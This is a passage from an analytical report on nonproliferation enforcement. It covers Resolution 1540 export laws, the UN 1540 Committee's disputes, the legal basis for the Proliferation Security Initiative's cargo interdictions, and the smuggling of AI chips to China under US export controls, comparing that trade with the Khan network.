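Pakistan acted first, passing an export-control act in September 2004, five months after the resolution and about four years after officials produced a draft. The act covers goods and technology related to nuclear and biological weapons and their delivery systems, with penalties of up to 14 years in prison. It applies to Pakistani citizens abroad and to people in the service of the state. A government scientist therefore needs a licence to export centrifuge drawings, which largely removes, for future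 cases, the uncertainty there was about Khan's status.

To enforce the act, a civilian licensing official would need the power to question the military organisations that run Pakistan's nuclear programme. The act does not by itself change the personal loyalties that defeated earlier checks on Khan. The best evidence that the act works would be a public record of inspections, refused licences and prosecutions, but Pakistan has published little of this.

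The United Arab Emirates passed a law in 2007 that controls exports, re-exports and goods in transit. In June 2010 Emirati officials said they had closed about 40 local and foreign companies in a crackdown on illicit trade with Iran. The reported closures are some evidence of enforcement, but the number does not show what the companies had shipped or whether a court convicted anyone.

Malaysia did not pass its Strategic Trade Act, which covers exports, transit, transshipment and brokering, until 2010. If Malaysia had had such a law in 2002, it could have charged Tahir with a crime.

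The resolution was probably not the only reason for these laws, since two of the three came years after it. In February 2007, a few months before the Emirati law, the US Commerce Department proposed a special category for countries through which traders diverted American goods. Malaysia's parliament took up its bill shortly before the prime minister attended a nuclear security summit in Washington in April 2010. Resolution 1540 helped American diplomats because the laws they requested were already a legal duty, but states treated that duty as urgent only under pressure, or the prospect of pressure, from a major trading partner.

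Some of Malaysia's neighbours are further behind. UNODA reports that six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, have export-control legislation, which leaves five without it 22 years after the resolution became binding. A network that found it too difficult to operate in Malaysia could look for a factory in one of those five countries.

### What the official figures count

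The 1540 Committee, which consists of all fifteen Council members, monitors how countries implement the resolution. By November 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted at least one report on their implementation, according to the committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). The committee had also received 48 voluntary action plans from 39 countries. In March 2026, 157 countries had a national contact point, one more than in November.

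These figures mostly measure reporting. The Council asked for reports on steps that governments "have taken or intend to take", so a country could submit one without having passed a law. Old reports also stay in the total. Liberia last submitted one in 2013 and was discussing an update with UN officials in April 2026.

A contact point is a named official or office, often in a foreign ministry or at a country's mission in New York, that other governments can approach. When British officials wanted to stop Pakistan's inverter purchases in 1978, they had to work out whom to approach in each supplier country. But a contact point does not inspect cargo, and the number of countries that have named one does not show how many would answer an urgent question about a ship.

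The committee's comprehensive reviews examine national laws more closely. Its experts use a table, known as a matrix, to record each country's legal and enforcement measures for the different duties in the resolution. The chair told the Council that the 2022 review had identified "significant progress", but that full implementation remained a long-term task.

A matrix can show that a law exists and which agency should enforce it, but is much less useful for judging whether the agency does so. A table of laws would have made the Netherlands, West Germany, South Africa and Turkey look fairly safe while their companies were supplying Pakistan or Libya.

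Officials who work on export controls recognise the problem. At a forum in Manila in March 2026, several argued that licensing procedures and control lists were no longer enough to judge whether a system worked. They also wanted to consider how early officials noticed a risk and how seriously companies and other institutions took their own checks. In May, an Albanian deputy defence minister acknowledged that people in southeastern Europe still did not understand export controls well enough.

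The committee can help countries that ask. By November 2025, 46 states and 20 international and regional organisations had offered assistance, but the committee had received only five new requests that year. This could mean that few governments needed help, or that those with the weakest controls lacked the staff or interest to apply. In September 2025 the committee approved its first technical guide to export controls, which countries do not have to follow.

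### Disputes over the committee and its experts

The Council created the committee for no more than two years but has since extended its mandate several times, most recently to the end of November 2032. The committee has no inspectors of its own and depends on a group of experts to examine national laws and advise governments. In March 2026 only six of the nine expert posts were filled, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

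The committee must approve its experts' proposals, and a single objection can block one. Council members disagree about how much freedom the experts should have. Russia wants to keep them under strict direction, while the United States wants less oversight. At an August 2025 meeting, described in the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, the American delegate accused Russia of keeping experts away from events, particularly those with Western sponsors or on sensitive subjects such as chemical weapons investigations. Russia replied that the committee had no mandate to supervise states and should not take up unrelated subjects such as sanctions or information security.

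States have a separate dispute over export controls. The United States accused China of blocking the committee's 2025 work programme by spreading a false account of how such controls affect trade. China rejected the accusation and called for an end to restrictions on developing countries' peaceful use of technology. Pakistan warned that supplier groups should not become "exclusive clubs" and repeated its proposal for a UN working group, open to all countries, on access to technology and refused sales. Pakistan had objected in 2004 to who made the rules, and it still has that objection to export controls.

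The committee never agreed on a programme for 2025, despite six revisions of the draft, but it adopted the 2026 programme after one revision. Laura Navalta, the British official who worked on it, told UNODA that the drafters had deliberately avoided subjects likely to cause disagreement. Disputes over the experts continued, and in March MacNaughtan complained that unwarranted objections were still keeping them from regional and thematic events.

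The committee also began 2026 without a chair because of a dispute over Iran, the Khan network's first customer. Council members normally agree on the chairs of all their committees together. Western members insisted on including the committee that oversees sanctions on Iran, which they say came back into force in 2025. China and Russia say those sanctions have expired and refuse to recognise the committee. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes a Colombian compromise that would have appointed the Iran committee's chair separately. China and Russia were apparently uncomfortable with it because it still required that committee to meet.

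On 19 August the ten elected members and the five countries due to join the Council in 2027 publicly protested against the delay, which they called the longest in the Council's history. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, said Russia was retaliating for the return of sanctions on Iran, with China's implicit support (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*).

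In the meantime, whichever country held the Council's monthly presidency took on the most urgent duties of every committee chair. As president in March, the United States presented the 1540 Committee's annual briefing. This arrangement keeps essential business moving, but a month gives a president little time to learn a subject or follow up with a government. According to Security Council Report, some members apparently did not want the committees to work too normally, because that would reduce the pressure to agree on chairs.

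The delay comes at a bad time because the committee must complete its next comprehensive review by December 2027. It agreed on a method in December 2025 and has begun updating the national matrices. Navalta expects translation to take longer because of UN staff cuts, and the vacancies among the experts have added to the work. South Korea has asked the committee to consider whether the matrix, last revised in 2017, still accounts adequately for new technology. The committee invited governments to send updated information by the end of May 2026, so much of the review will again depend on what they report about themselves.

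## The Proliferation Security Initiative and the interception of cargo

On 9 December 2002 the Spanish frigate Navarra stopped the freighter So San in the Arabian Sea. The United States had tracked the ship since shortly after it left North Korea and had asked Spain to intercept it. The boarding party found 15 Scud missiles, 15 warheads and missile fuel under sacks of cement. Yemen protested that it had bought the missiles for its own defence, and they arrived there on 14 December. Kerr reports in *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles* that the White House explained it had the authority to stop the ship but no "clear authority to seize the shipment".

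The Spanish navy had a legal reason to board the So San, because the ship showed no flag and a warship may check the nationality of such a vessel. Ahlström (2005) notes in *The Proliferation Security Initiative* that the ship was on Cambodia's register and that sources disagree about whether it was flying the Cambodian flag. Dunne (2013), a former British customs official, doubts in *The Proliferation Security Initiative* that a nationality check could justify searching the hold. Keeping the missiles would have been even harder to defend, because the sale was legal. The decision to release them was also political. Yemen was helping the United States against terrorism, and the White House spokesman suggested this was an important factor.

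### What a government agrees to when it joins

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in Krakow on 31 May 2003. Its members agree to help each other stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that deliver them, and related goods. John Bolton, the American official who did most to promote it, told Arms Control Today that export controls had failed to end a "thriving black market" in such goods. The initiative has no treaty, secretariat or budget, and its members describe it as an activity, not an organisation. A smaller Operational Experts Group, which had 21 members in 2013, plans exercises and compares experience from real cases.

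A government joins by publicly endorsing a short text that the 11 founding countries agreed in Paris on 4 September 2003, available as the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Statement of Interdiction Principles* (2018). Members undertake to stop suspect shipments, alone or together, to share information about them quickly, and to strengthen their laws where necessary. They also commit themselves to six specific actions:

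- not carrying such cargo, or letting anyone under their jurisdiction carry it;
- searching ships that fly their own flag, if they reasonably suspect them;
- "seriously" considering requests from other governments to board those ships;
- stopping suspect ships in their own ports and waters;
- making suspect aircraft land for inspection, or refusing to let them fly over;
- inspecting suspect cargo at their transshipment points.

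All six commitments apply only as far as a member's own laws and international law permit. If customs officers have no legal power to open a container, their government does not break its commitment by letting the container through.

The Statement is broader than the main prohibitions in Resolution 1540 because it covers states that seek weapons as well as private traders. Libya would have qualified as a buyer and the Khan network as a seller. But the members have no common list of targets, so those involved in each case decide who is "of proliferation concern".

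### Ports, territorial waters and the high seas

The initiative gave its members no new legal powers. Their powers over a ship depend mostly on where it is, under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

Governments have the most freedom to intercept cargo in port, where national customs law applies. Officers can open a container, hold it and seize the contents if their own law allows. A country also has sovereignty over its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, but foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lists 12 activities that make a passage no longer innocent, and carrying weapons materials is not one of them. Most governments therefore think they cannot board a ship that is only passing through. A few believe they could pass laws to allow it.

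On the high seas, only a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, has jurisdiction over it. Other navies may board without permission in a few cases, such as piracy, the slave trade or a ship without nationality, but not for weapons smuggling. A navy that suspects a properly registered ship of smuggling weapons must therefore ask the flag state for permission to board. That state may have little connection with the owner, the crew or the cargo, because many owners choose a registry for its convenient rules.

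Even with consent, a boarding party can rarely reach and open one particular container in a stack at sea, and the ship's papers are unlikely to show what is really inside. Dunne finds that the usual solution is to persuade the owner to divert the ship to a friendly port. The authorities did this with the BBC China, which flew the flag of Antigua and Barbuda but had a German owner, who agreed to send it to Italy.

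Most interceptions take place entirely in port. One government tells another that a suspect container is on its way, and customs officers look for it in the ship's manifest. They have little time if the container is due to stay on board, and many countries give them limited powers over such cargo. A container that has to change ships, as the Malaysian centrifuge parts did in Dubai, is easier to intercept because it waits on the quay or in a warehouse.

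In some member countries, customs authorities must pay for the disruption if the goods they stop turn out to be legal, and Dunne says this has made officials reluctant to look for suspect cargo. Some authorities will act only on evidence of an offence, which is a much higher standard than the "reasonable" suspicion mentioned in the Statement.

### Boarding agreements, the 2005 protocol and UN sanctions

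The United States tried to speed up flag-state consent by negotiating ship-boarding agreements, which set out in advance how it can ask to search a partner country's ships. It signed the first with Liberia in February 2004 and had 11 by 2013. The partners include Antigua and Barbuda, as well as Panama and Liberia, which have the most foreign-owned ships on their registers. These are sensible choices because a few registries cover a large part of world shipping. But nobody has published the number of boardings under the agreements, and as of 2013 no other member of the experts group had signed any.

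A 2005 protocol to the main treaty on unlawful acts at sea, in force since July 2010, went further by creating criminal offences. Countries that ratify it must make it a crime to transport nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or equipment that contributes significantly to making them if the person intends it for that purpose. The protocol also sets rules for boarding ships with the flag state's consent. Prosecutors would have to prove what the accused knew, as in the trials of Khan's suppliers. The protocol could cover a trader who knowingly shipped centrifuge parts to Libya, but not a captain who believed the crates held used machinery. By 2013 not all members of the experts group had signed the protocol, and fewer still had ratified it.

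UN sanctions had more effect because they made particular cargoes illegal. Resolution 1718 of 2006 banned North Korean missile exports, so a shipment like the So San's would now be contraband. Even then, Dunne points out, Spain would need Cambodia's permission to board a Cambodian-flagged ship, and could lawfully keep the missiles only if Cambodia had written the ban into its own law. Resolution 1929 of 2010 provided for port and airport inspections of cargo to and from Iran on reasonable suspicion, but governments still needed the flag state's consent to inspect ships on the high seas.

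The sanctions on Iran are now a weaker basis for action than those on North Korea. In a joint statement published by the Australian Department of Defence (2025), members who met in Tokyo in December 2025 promised to carry out the "recently reapplied" resolutions on Iran. China and Russia regard those resolutions as expired, and a flag state that sided with them could refuse a request to search a ship bound for Iran.

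### Who has joined and who stays out

The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) has 116 entries, and the Tokyo statement gives the same total a year later. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) lists 105 countries and the Holy See as members in June 2018. Many of the places the Khan network used are now members, including the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, Switzerland and Malaysia. Malaysia joined only after April 2013. Libya, Yemen and Cambodia are also members.

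Pakistan, South Africa, China, India, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico, Egypt, Iran and North Korea are not members. Russia had doubts about the legality of intercepting cargo in transit but joined on 31 May 2004, as reported in Arms Control Today's *Russia Joins Proliferation Security Initiative*. It still belonged to the experts group in 2013 but is missing from the 2024 list. China and Russia, two of the Security Council's five permanent members, are therefore outside the initiative.

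China's stated objection is also legal. *China Won't Sign On To PSI* (Lanfranco, 2005) reports that in September 2005 China's senior arms-control official cited doubts about the legality of interceptions. India and Pakistan have raised similar questions. Some critics also say the initiative bypasses the United Nations, although Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, publicly welcomed it in 2005.

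Supporters have a good answer to the legal objection, since the Statement commits members to act within international law. A member could interpret that law aggressively, but it could do so without joining the initiative. The complaint that the initiative is selective is harder to dismiss. In *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* (2008), Boese reports that Washington saw the initiative as a tool against Iran, North Korea and Syria, but not against friends such as India and Pakistan, which had also built secret purchasing networks.

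Some governments stay out for the more practical reason that they think they lack the ships or staff to do what members promise. Others cooperate without joining. In 2009, for example, American diplomats approached China about North Korean flights to Iran through Chinese airspace.

### Who deserves the credit for the BBC China?

The Bush administration's preferred evidence for the initiative was the seizure of the BBC China in October 2003. In February 2004 Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, said the initiative had "proven its worth" by stopping the ship. In September 2004 Bolton said the seizure had played a major and perhaps decisive part in Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes.

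John Wolf, who was assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the seizure, disagreed. He told the magazine Arms Control Today in May 2005 that the operation was "separate" from the initiative and had come out of earlier efforts to track the Khan network. A foreign official familiar with the operation said it was in the spirit of the initiative but not part of it. Boese's *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* reports both statements.

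The administration then briefly changed its wording. On 27 May 2005 Rice, by then secretary of state, still described the seizure as an important success of the initiative. Four days later she said only that the initiative had provided the "framework for action". Her spokesman explained that other efforts had contributed and that the initiative had been at an early stage. In August an opinion article under her name again called the seizure an early success, as Arms Control Wonk's *Did You Get That Memo?* (2005) pointed out.

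Stephen Rademaker, another assistant secretary of state, argued that the distinction was meaningless. The initiative existed to make such operations easier, he said, so any success involving its members was a success for the initiative. All four governments in the operation (American, British, German and Italian) were founding members.

The dates support Wolf. The CIA's operation against the network began before the initiative, and the containers left Malaysia in August 2003, before the founders had agreed on the Statement. The diversion needed only the cooperation of a shipowner and a port, and Germany had stopped weapons-related cargo in transit before. It is plausible, but unproven, that the initiative helped by getting German and Italian officials used to working with the Americans on such cases.

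The question matters because Libya was the best public evidence that the initiative worked. If success there depended on the CIA's informants, a government cannot expect similar results just by joining the initiative.

### Five disclosed cases and no total

American officials have claimed many other successes. In 2005 Rice cited 11 in nine months. In July 2006 Robert Joseph, who had helped to design the initiative, said it had played a key role in stopping more than 30 shipments, according to Arms Control Today. In May 2008 he and a former colleague wrote of "dozens". Later that month the US government described five cases to foreign officials, and Boese published the details.

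| Date | Cargo | How governments stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Coolers for Iran's heavy-water reactor programme | A European government refused an export licence after an American tip |
| November 2006 | Steel plates for Iran, possibly for missiles | A third country stopped them on the way and returned them |
| February 2007 | Equipment for Syria that could test missile components | Port authorities seized it and returned it to the United States |
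| April 2007 | A chemical for Iran, usable in rocket fuel | An Asian port received the diverted cargo and sent it back |
| June 2007 | Suspected missile cargo from North Korea to Syria | A government refused to let the Syrian plane fly over |

Officials handled the five cases with licences, port inspections and flight permissions, and no sailors boarded a ship on the high seas. In two cases the goods never left the supplier's territory. Boese notes that four of the transactions already broke national export law or UN resolutions, so nobody can know whether governments would have stopped them without the initiative. The cases do show successful cooperation, including against ordinary industrial goods of the kind the Khan network bought.

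An independent count of interceptions would need reports from the governments involved, which rarely provide them. Most cases begin with secret intelligence, and publicity could expose an informant or show smugglers how officials found them. Members keep some operations secret from each other, so even American officials said in 2008 that they did not know the total. Dunne considers annual statistics impossible to compile.

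There is also no agreement on what to count. One American official defined success as stopping "anything from going to a proliferation destination". By that definition, every licence a member refused could count as a success for the initiative, including licences of the kind Britain refused for its inverters in 1978. Even an accurate total would mean little without an estimate of how many shipments got through.

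In *Putting PSI into Perspective*, Cirincione and Williams (2005) called the initiative a good programme "puffed up out of proportion" and saw it as a useful extension of export controls. The five cases fit that description much better than they fit Bolton's prediction, recalled in *Arms Control Today*, that the initiative would eventually shut down the trade.

### What interception cannot reach

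Interception depends on somebody reporting the shipment. In every scenario Dunne uses to explain the initiative, one government already has information about a particular cargo. Routine inspection is a poor substitute, because a trader can describe centrifuge parts as used machinery and officials cannot open every container. Information does not guarantee action either, since the American and British services apparently watched the Libyan sale for years before they stopped a shipment.

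Even a good tip may cover only part of a cargo, as when officials missed the motor assemblies on the BBC China. Smaller consignments are even harder to find. A courier could have carried the drawings and the few parts that Iran says it received in 1987.

Drawings can now be sent over the internet instead of by courier, so they no longer have to pass through a port or customs post. *PSI Celebrates 20 Years* (Davenport, 2023) describes the initiative's anniversary meeting in South Korea, where members discussed new threats. Their joint statement mentions "intangible technology transfers" and the use of cryptocurrency to pay for weapons goods. Boarding ships does not stop electronic transfers, but governments can require licences for them and use police and intelligence services to investigate the senders.

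Aircraft give governments less time to act. According to figures Dunne cites for 2008, air freight made up less than 1 per cent of world trade by volume but 13 per cent by value, so it suits small, expensive components. Governments have no legal basis for intercepting a suspect plane in international airspace. Over their own territory they can refuse permission to fly, demand a landing or, in an extreme case, send fighters to force one. Turkey once let an Iranian cargo plane cross its airspace to Syria only on condition that it landed, then found small arms, ammunition and mortar shells on board. These methods work only if the route crosses the territory of a willing government. Pakistan's missile trade with North Korea gave Khan a way to send centrifuges there, and the direct route between the two countries crosses China.

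Intercepting cargo at a land border is legally simple, since customs officers can normally inspect whatever enters or leaves their country. But it works only if at least one of the two governments wants to stop the goods. If both are willing to trade, no third country has a chance to inspect the cargo.

### The case for the initiative, and its recent work

Supporters say that critics judge the initiative by the wrong standard. Rademaker told Boese that he was "mystified" by attempts to measure it in numbers of seizures, when its real effect was to complicate smugglers' work. Wolf, who had said it did not deserve the credit for the BBC China interception, still thought it could be very important "if made to work", because it raised the price of the trade and narrowed the routes. Joseph also defended the secrecy, arguing that discreet action gives smugglers fewer clues about how to avoid detection.

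These are reasonable arguments, and the initiative costs little. It also lets officials in different countries meet before they need each other's help. But the claim that it makes smuggling harder or more expensive needs evidence about prices, delays or abandoned deals. Supporters have offered very little, and point instead to growing capabilities, such as the boarding agreements and the 35 exercises held by mid-2008, in which more than 70 countries had taken part.

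Exercises are better evidence if they resemble real cases. Dunne complains that too many of them involved warships. The US Navy led three of the four live exercises in 2012, although customs officers do most of the real work. He prefers a discussion exercise held in Dubai that year, in which officials worked through the search of a single container in port and the legal problems it raised.

The recent programme is more mixed. Experts from 26 countries attended Exercise Pacific Shield in Tokyo from 2 to 4 December 2025. Naval and coast guard units from Japan, Australia, South Korea and the United States practised at sea, while Japanese customs, police and coast guard officers ran a port exercise in Tokyo Bay. Members also held an exercise in France and regional meetings for the Balkans and for the Nordic and Baltic countries that year, according to the Proliferation Security Initiative's *PSI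 Statements and Press Releases*. In June 2026 the United States and Norway hosted another Nordic and Baltic meeting, this time in Oslo. INSS's *NDU Facilitates Counterproliferation Tabletop Exercise During Nordic-Baltic PSI Engagement in Norway* (2026) describes the meeting's one-day discussion exercise.

The Tokyo statement describes the initiative as effective but does not mention any cargo that its members had stopped. The initiative's contribution is even harder to identify because other operations overlap with it. New Zealand, a member that had agreed to host the next Pacific exercise in 2026, sent its navy on a three-month patrol that year to help enforce UN sanctions on North Korea, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Conducts UN Patrol Targeting North Korean Sanctions Avoidance*. Under Rademaker's definition, any banned cargo the patrol helped to stop would count as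 a success for the initiative, even if New Zealand had acted only because of the sanctions.

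## AI chips: smuggling under export controls since 2022

In 2003 the Khan network was sending centrifuge parts from Malaysia to Libya through Dubai. American prosecutors now allege that smugglers use Malaysia and Singapore to get AI chips, another controlled product, into China. AI chips are processors that companies use in large numbers to train and run AI models, and a few American designers, chiefly Nvidia, lead the market. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022, but it has changed several times which chips, buyers and countries the restrictions cover.

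### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It applied to advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making semiconductors, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get for advanced military and civilian AI.

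Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its performance. BIS measures this as "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A designer can respond with a chip that falls just under the limit, much as a centrifuge buyer could order a slightly weaker metal. Nvidia could legally sell its H20 chip to China until April 2025, when the US government restricted it too.

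Since 2023, companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China have needed a licence for advanced chips even if they want to use them in other countries. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. American companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

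The replacement took 18 months, and meanwhile exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) relays a Reuters report on whether Chinese AI companies had used this uncertainty to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. After a year of uncertainty, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance on 31 May 2026 stating that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies predated the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied. If so, any such purchases made without a licence were illegal.

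Policy on direct sales to China, by contrast, loosened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips, and they now consider each application separately. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, which the same administration had restricted nine months earlier.

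The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American customers' orders, and that shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample before export to confirm the chips' capabilities, though this test cannot show where the chips end up. Oddly, the rule gave a Chinese company some chance of approval to import H200s into China, while officials would still presume against a licence for its subsidiary in Malaysia.

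A company can use a chip without owning it by renting time in a foreign data centre over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

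Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million TPP, at one site or across several linked ones. The chips eligible for China under the January rule all have less than 21,000 TPP, so reaching the threshold would take more than 570 of them. Owners who bought chips for another purpose also need a licence before making them available to Chinese customers on this scale, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one.

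The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned buyers, because traders might divert the chips. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new control on data centres works much like a catch-all control and has the same weakness, since it applies only if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, who the real customer is.

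### Estimates of how many chips reach China

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

The figure is an estimate from a model. CNAS assumed two main smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud-computing companies abroad, buy much larger quantities directly from manufacturers, and divert a portion. Nobody knows how many such companies exist or how much they order, so CNAS gave each of these quantities a range of plausible values, based on reported cases where possible. It then ran a Monte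 Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picked values from the ranges and calculated a total each time. The median is the middle value of those totals.

Six news organisations independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips. Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. It calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers can advertise chips they do not have, and several sellers can advertise the same chips.

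CNAS estimates that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the capacity for training AI models that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. For running trained models, the median was 6 per cent. The range is so wide that smuggling could be either a nuisance or a serious breach of the controls. CNAS's model also cannot correct for a possible bias in its evidence. If journalists mostly hear about unusually large deals, the typical order is smaller than the reported ones suggest.

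C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that traces illicit trade through public records, counted only what it could document. In a September 2026 study, it identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that traders diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry.

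The two studies' figures differ enormously. The universities paid about $30,000 a chip, and the $120 million order works out at $50,000 a chip. At those prices, the 50 shipments contained only a few hundred chips, while CNAS's median estimate would be worth between $4 billion and $7 billion. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the available records named explicitly, and smugglers have good reason to disguise them. CNAS mentions shipments labelled as tea or toys.

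An intermediate figure comes from a press estimate, cited by engineers at Texas A&M University, that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At the same prices, that would be roughly 20,000 to 33,000 chips, or a yearly rate somewhat below CNAS's median. This is another estimate and covers a later period, so it hardly confirms the model, but it suggests that 10,000 chips a year is too low.

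### The California cases and the Libyan order

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) also summarises two American prosecutions. In August 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals living in California with shipping restricted Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The alleged exports began in October 2022, the month the controls started, and continued until July 2025. On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user paperwork. A court has yet to test the Earthmade allegations.

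If the allegations are true, the most obvious resemblance to the Libyan order is the use of intermediaries. Scomi, the Malaysian manufacturer, apparently did not know it was making centrifuge parts, and chip designers may not know who ends up with their products. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia sells some chips directly to the final customer, but others pass through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips.

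BIS interprets knowledge fairly strictly, so a seller who notices warning signs must ask questions and cannot escape liability by avoiding information. Malaysia had no such rule when Scomi took its order.

Smugglers in both trades use third countries to make a forbidden sale look like two permitted ones. To prevent this, American law still applies to the goods after they leave the country, so a foreign reseller who sends a restricted chip to China is liable even if the sale never touches the United States. This gives the United States a stronger claim than Germany had over the aluminium that a German company's Singapore subsidiary sold to Scomi. But the law is hard to enforce, because American officials cannot simply examine a foreign company's records or search its warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald think tracking chips after a foreign company has bought them may be impractical without formal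 cooperation from its government.

Malaysia has had a role in both the Khan network's nuclear trade and the smuggling of AI chips. It has had an export-control law since 2010, but American prosecutors still describe it as a route for smugglers, which suggests that legislation has not solved the problem. One reason may be that customs officers enforce their own country's control list and priorities rather than those of the United States.

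False end-user statements also appear in both trades. With Scomi's machine tools, only the purpose was hidden. Chip smugglers have little need to lie about purpose, because Chinese companies mostly want AI chips for the same work as everyone else. They lie instead about who will have the chips and where. That should be easier to check, since it means finding out whether the chips are in the building the buyer named.

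But hardly anyone was checking, and detection came late. Rajaraman and colleagues note that investigators reconstructed these cases from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. The alleged Los Angeles exports went on for almost three years, about as long as American and British intelligence reportedly watched the Libyan order before stopping a shipment. The delay in the chip cases looks more like a lack of staff than a decision to wait. CNAS calculates that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made more than twice what BIS spent on enforcing export controls in a year.

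### Where chips differ from centrifuge parts

The Khan network, with suppliers in 13 countries, showed that many ordinary workshops can together supply a centrifuge plant. But very few companies can design or manufacture a leading AI chip, so almost every smuggled chip was once in the hands of a company that the United States can regulate. Governments never had this point of control over centrifuges. CNAS had hardware information for 22 notable AI models developed in China by 2025, and found that only two had been trained on Chinese chips.

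But chips are also mass-produced and work on arrival. Libya's centrifuge parts were useless without rotors and experienced engineers. A Chinese data centre that receives a server needs no secret drawings or foreign instructors, and a shipment of 500 chips is useful even if the next 500 never come. Seizing part of a chip order therefore does much less damage to the buyer than seizing part of a centrifuge order.

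The buyers are respectable as well. An order for 10,000 sets of centrifuge casings would have alarmed anyone who recognised the parts, whereas large orders for AI chips are normal business. Press reports describe Megaspeed, a Singapore company, as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with imports of $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025, at least 46 times what Libya is thought to have paid the Khan network. C4ADS finds that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. This is a reason to investigate the ownership, not evidence that the company smuggled anything. Illegal purchases would be hard to pick out from a legal trade of this size.

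Scale also helps enforcers because a few hundred extra chips make almost no difference to a country with China's computing capacity. Even CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips came to only about a tenth of the training capacity that China acquired in a year. Chip controls can therefore be worth having even if some chips get through. A single leak of centrifuge drawings was far more serious, because a government with good engineers could use them for decades.

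Renting chips has no close parallel in the Libyan case. The nearest nuclear equivalent is paying a foreign plant to enrich uranium, which gets the customer the product without owning the machines. But enriched uranium has to cross a border and, in most countries, comes under safeguards when it arrives, whereas the results of a computation travel over a network and no inspector accounts for them.

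The largest difference is legal. Libya had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to seek nuclear weapons, so other governments could treat its order as a breach of a shared rule. China has not agreed to forgo American chips, and Resolution 1540 and the Proliferation Security Initiative do not oblige Malaysia or Singapore to stop a shipment of ordinary AI servers. Singapore charged its three suspects with fraud, in effect prosecuting them for deceiving the supplier.

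Changes in US policy make cooperation even harder. A foreign customs service has good reason to question spending money on finding H200s when the United States might license their sale to China directly. The Khan network's customers, by contrast, had no prospect of legally buying the machines it sold them.

### Checking where the chips are

Avellar and Grunewald review methods that regulators could put into practice within about a year. The table covers six of them.

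| Method | What it could show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting the data centre | That particular chips are in the building | Expensive, and staff can stage the equipment |
| Inspecting by video | Much the same, at lower cost | Easier to fake, including with AI-generated video |
| Asking for a chip back at short notice | That the buyer still has that chip | Disruptive for the buyer |
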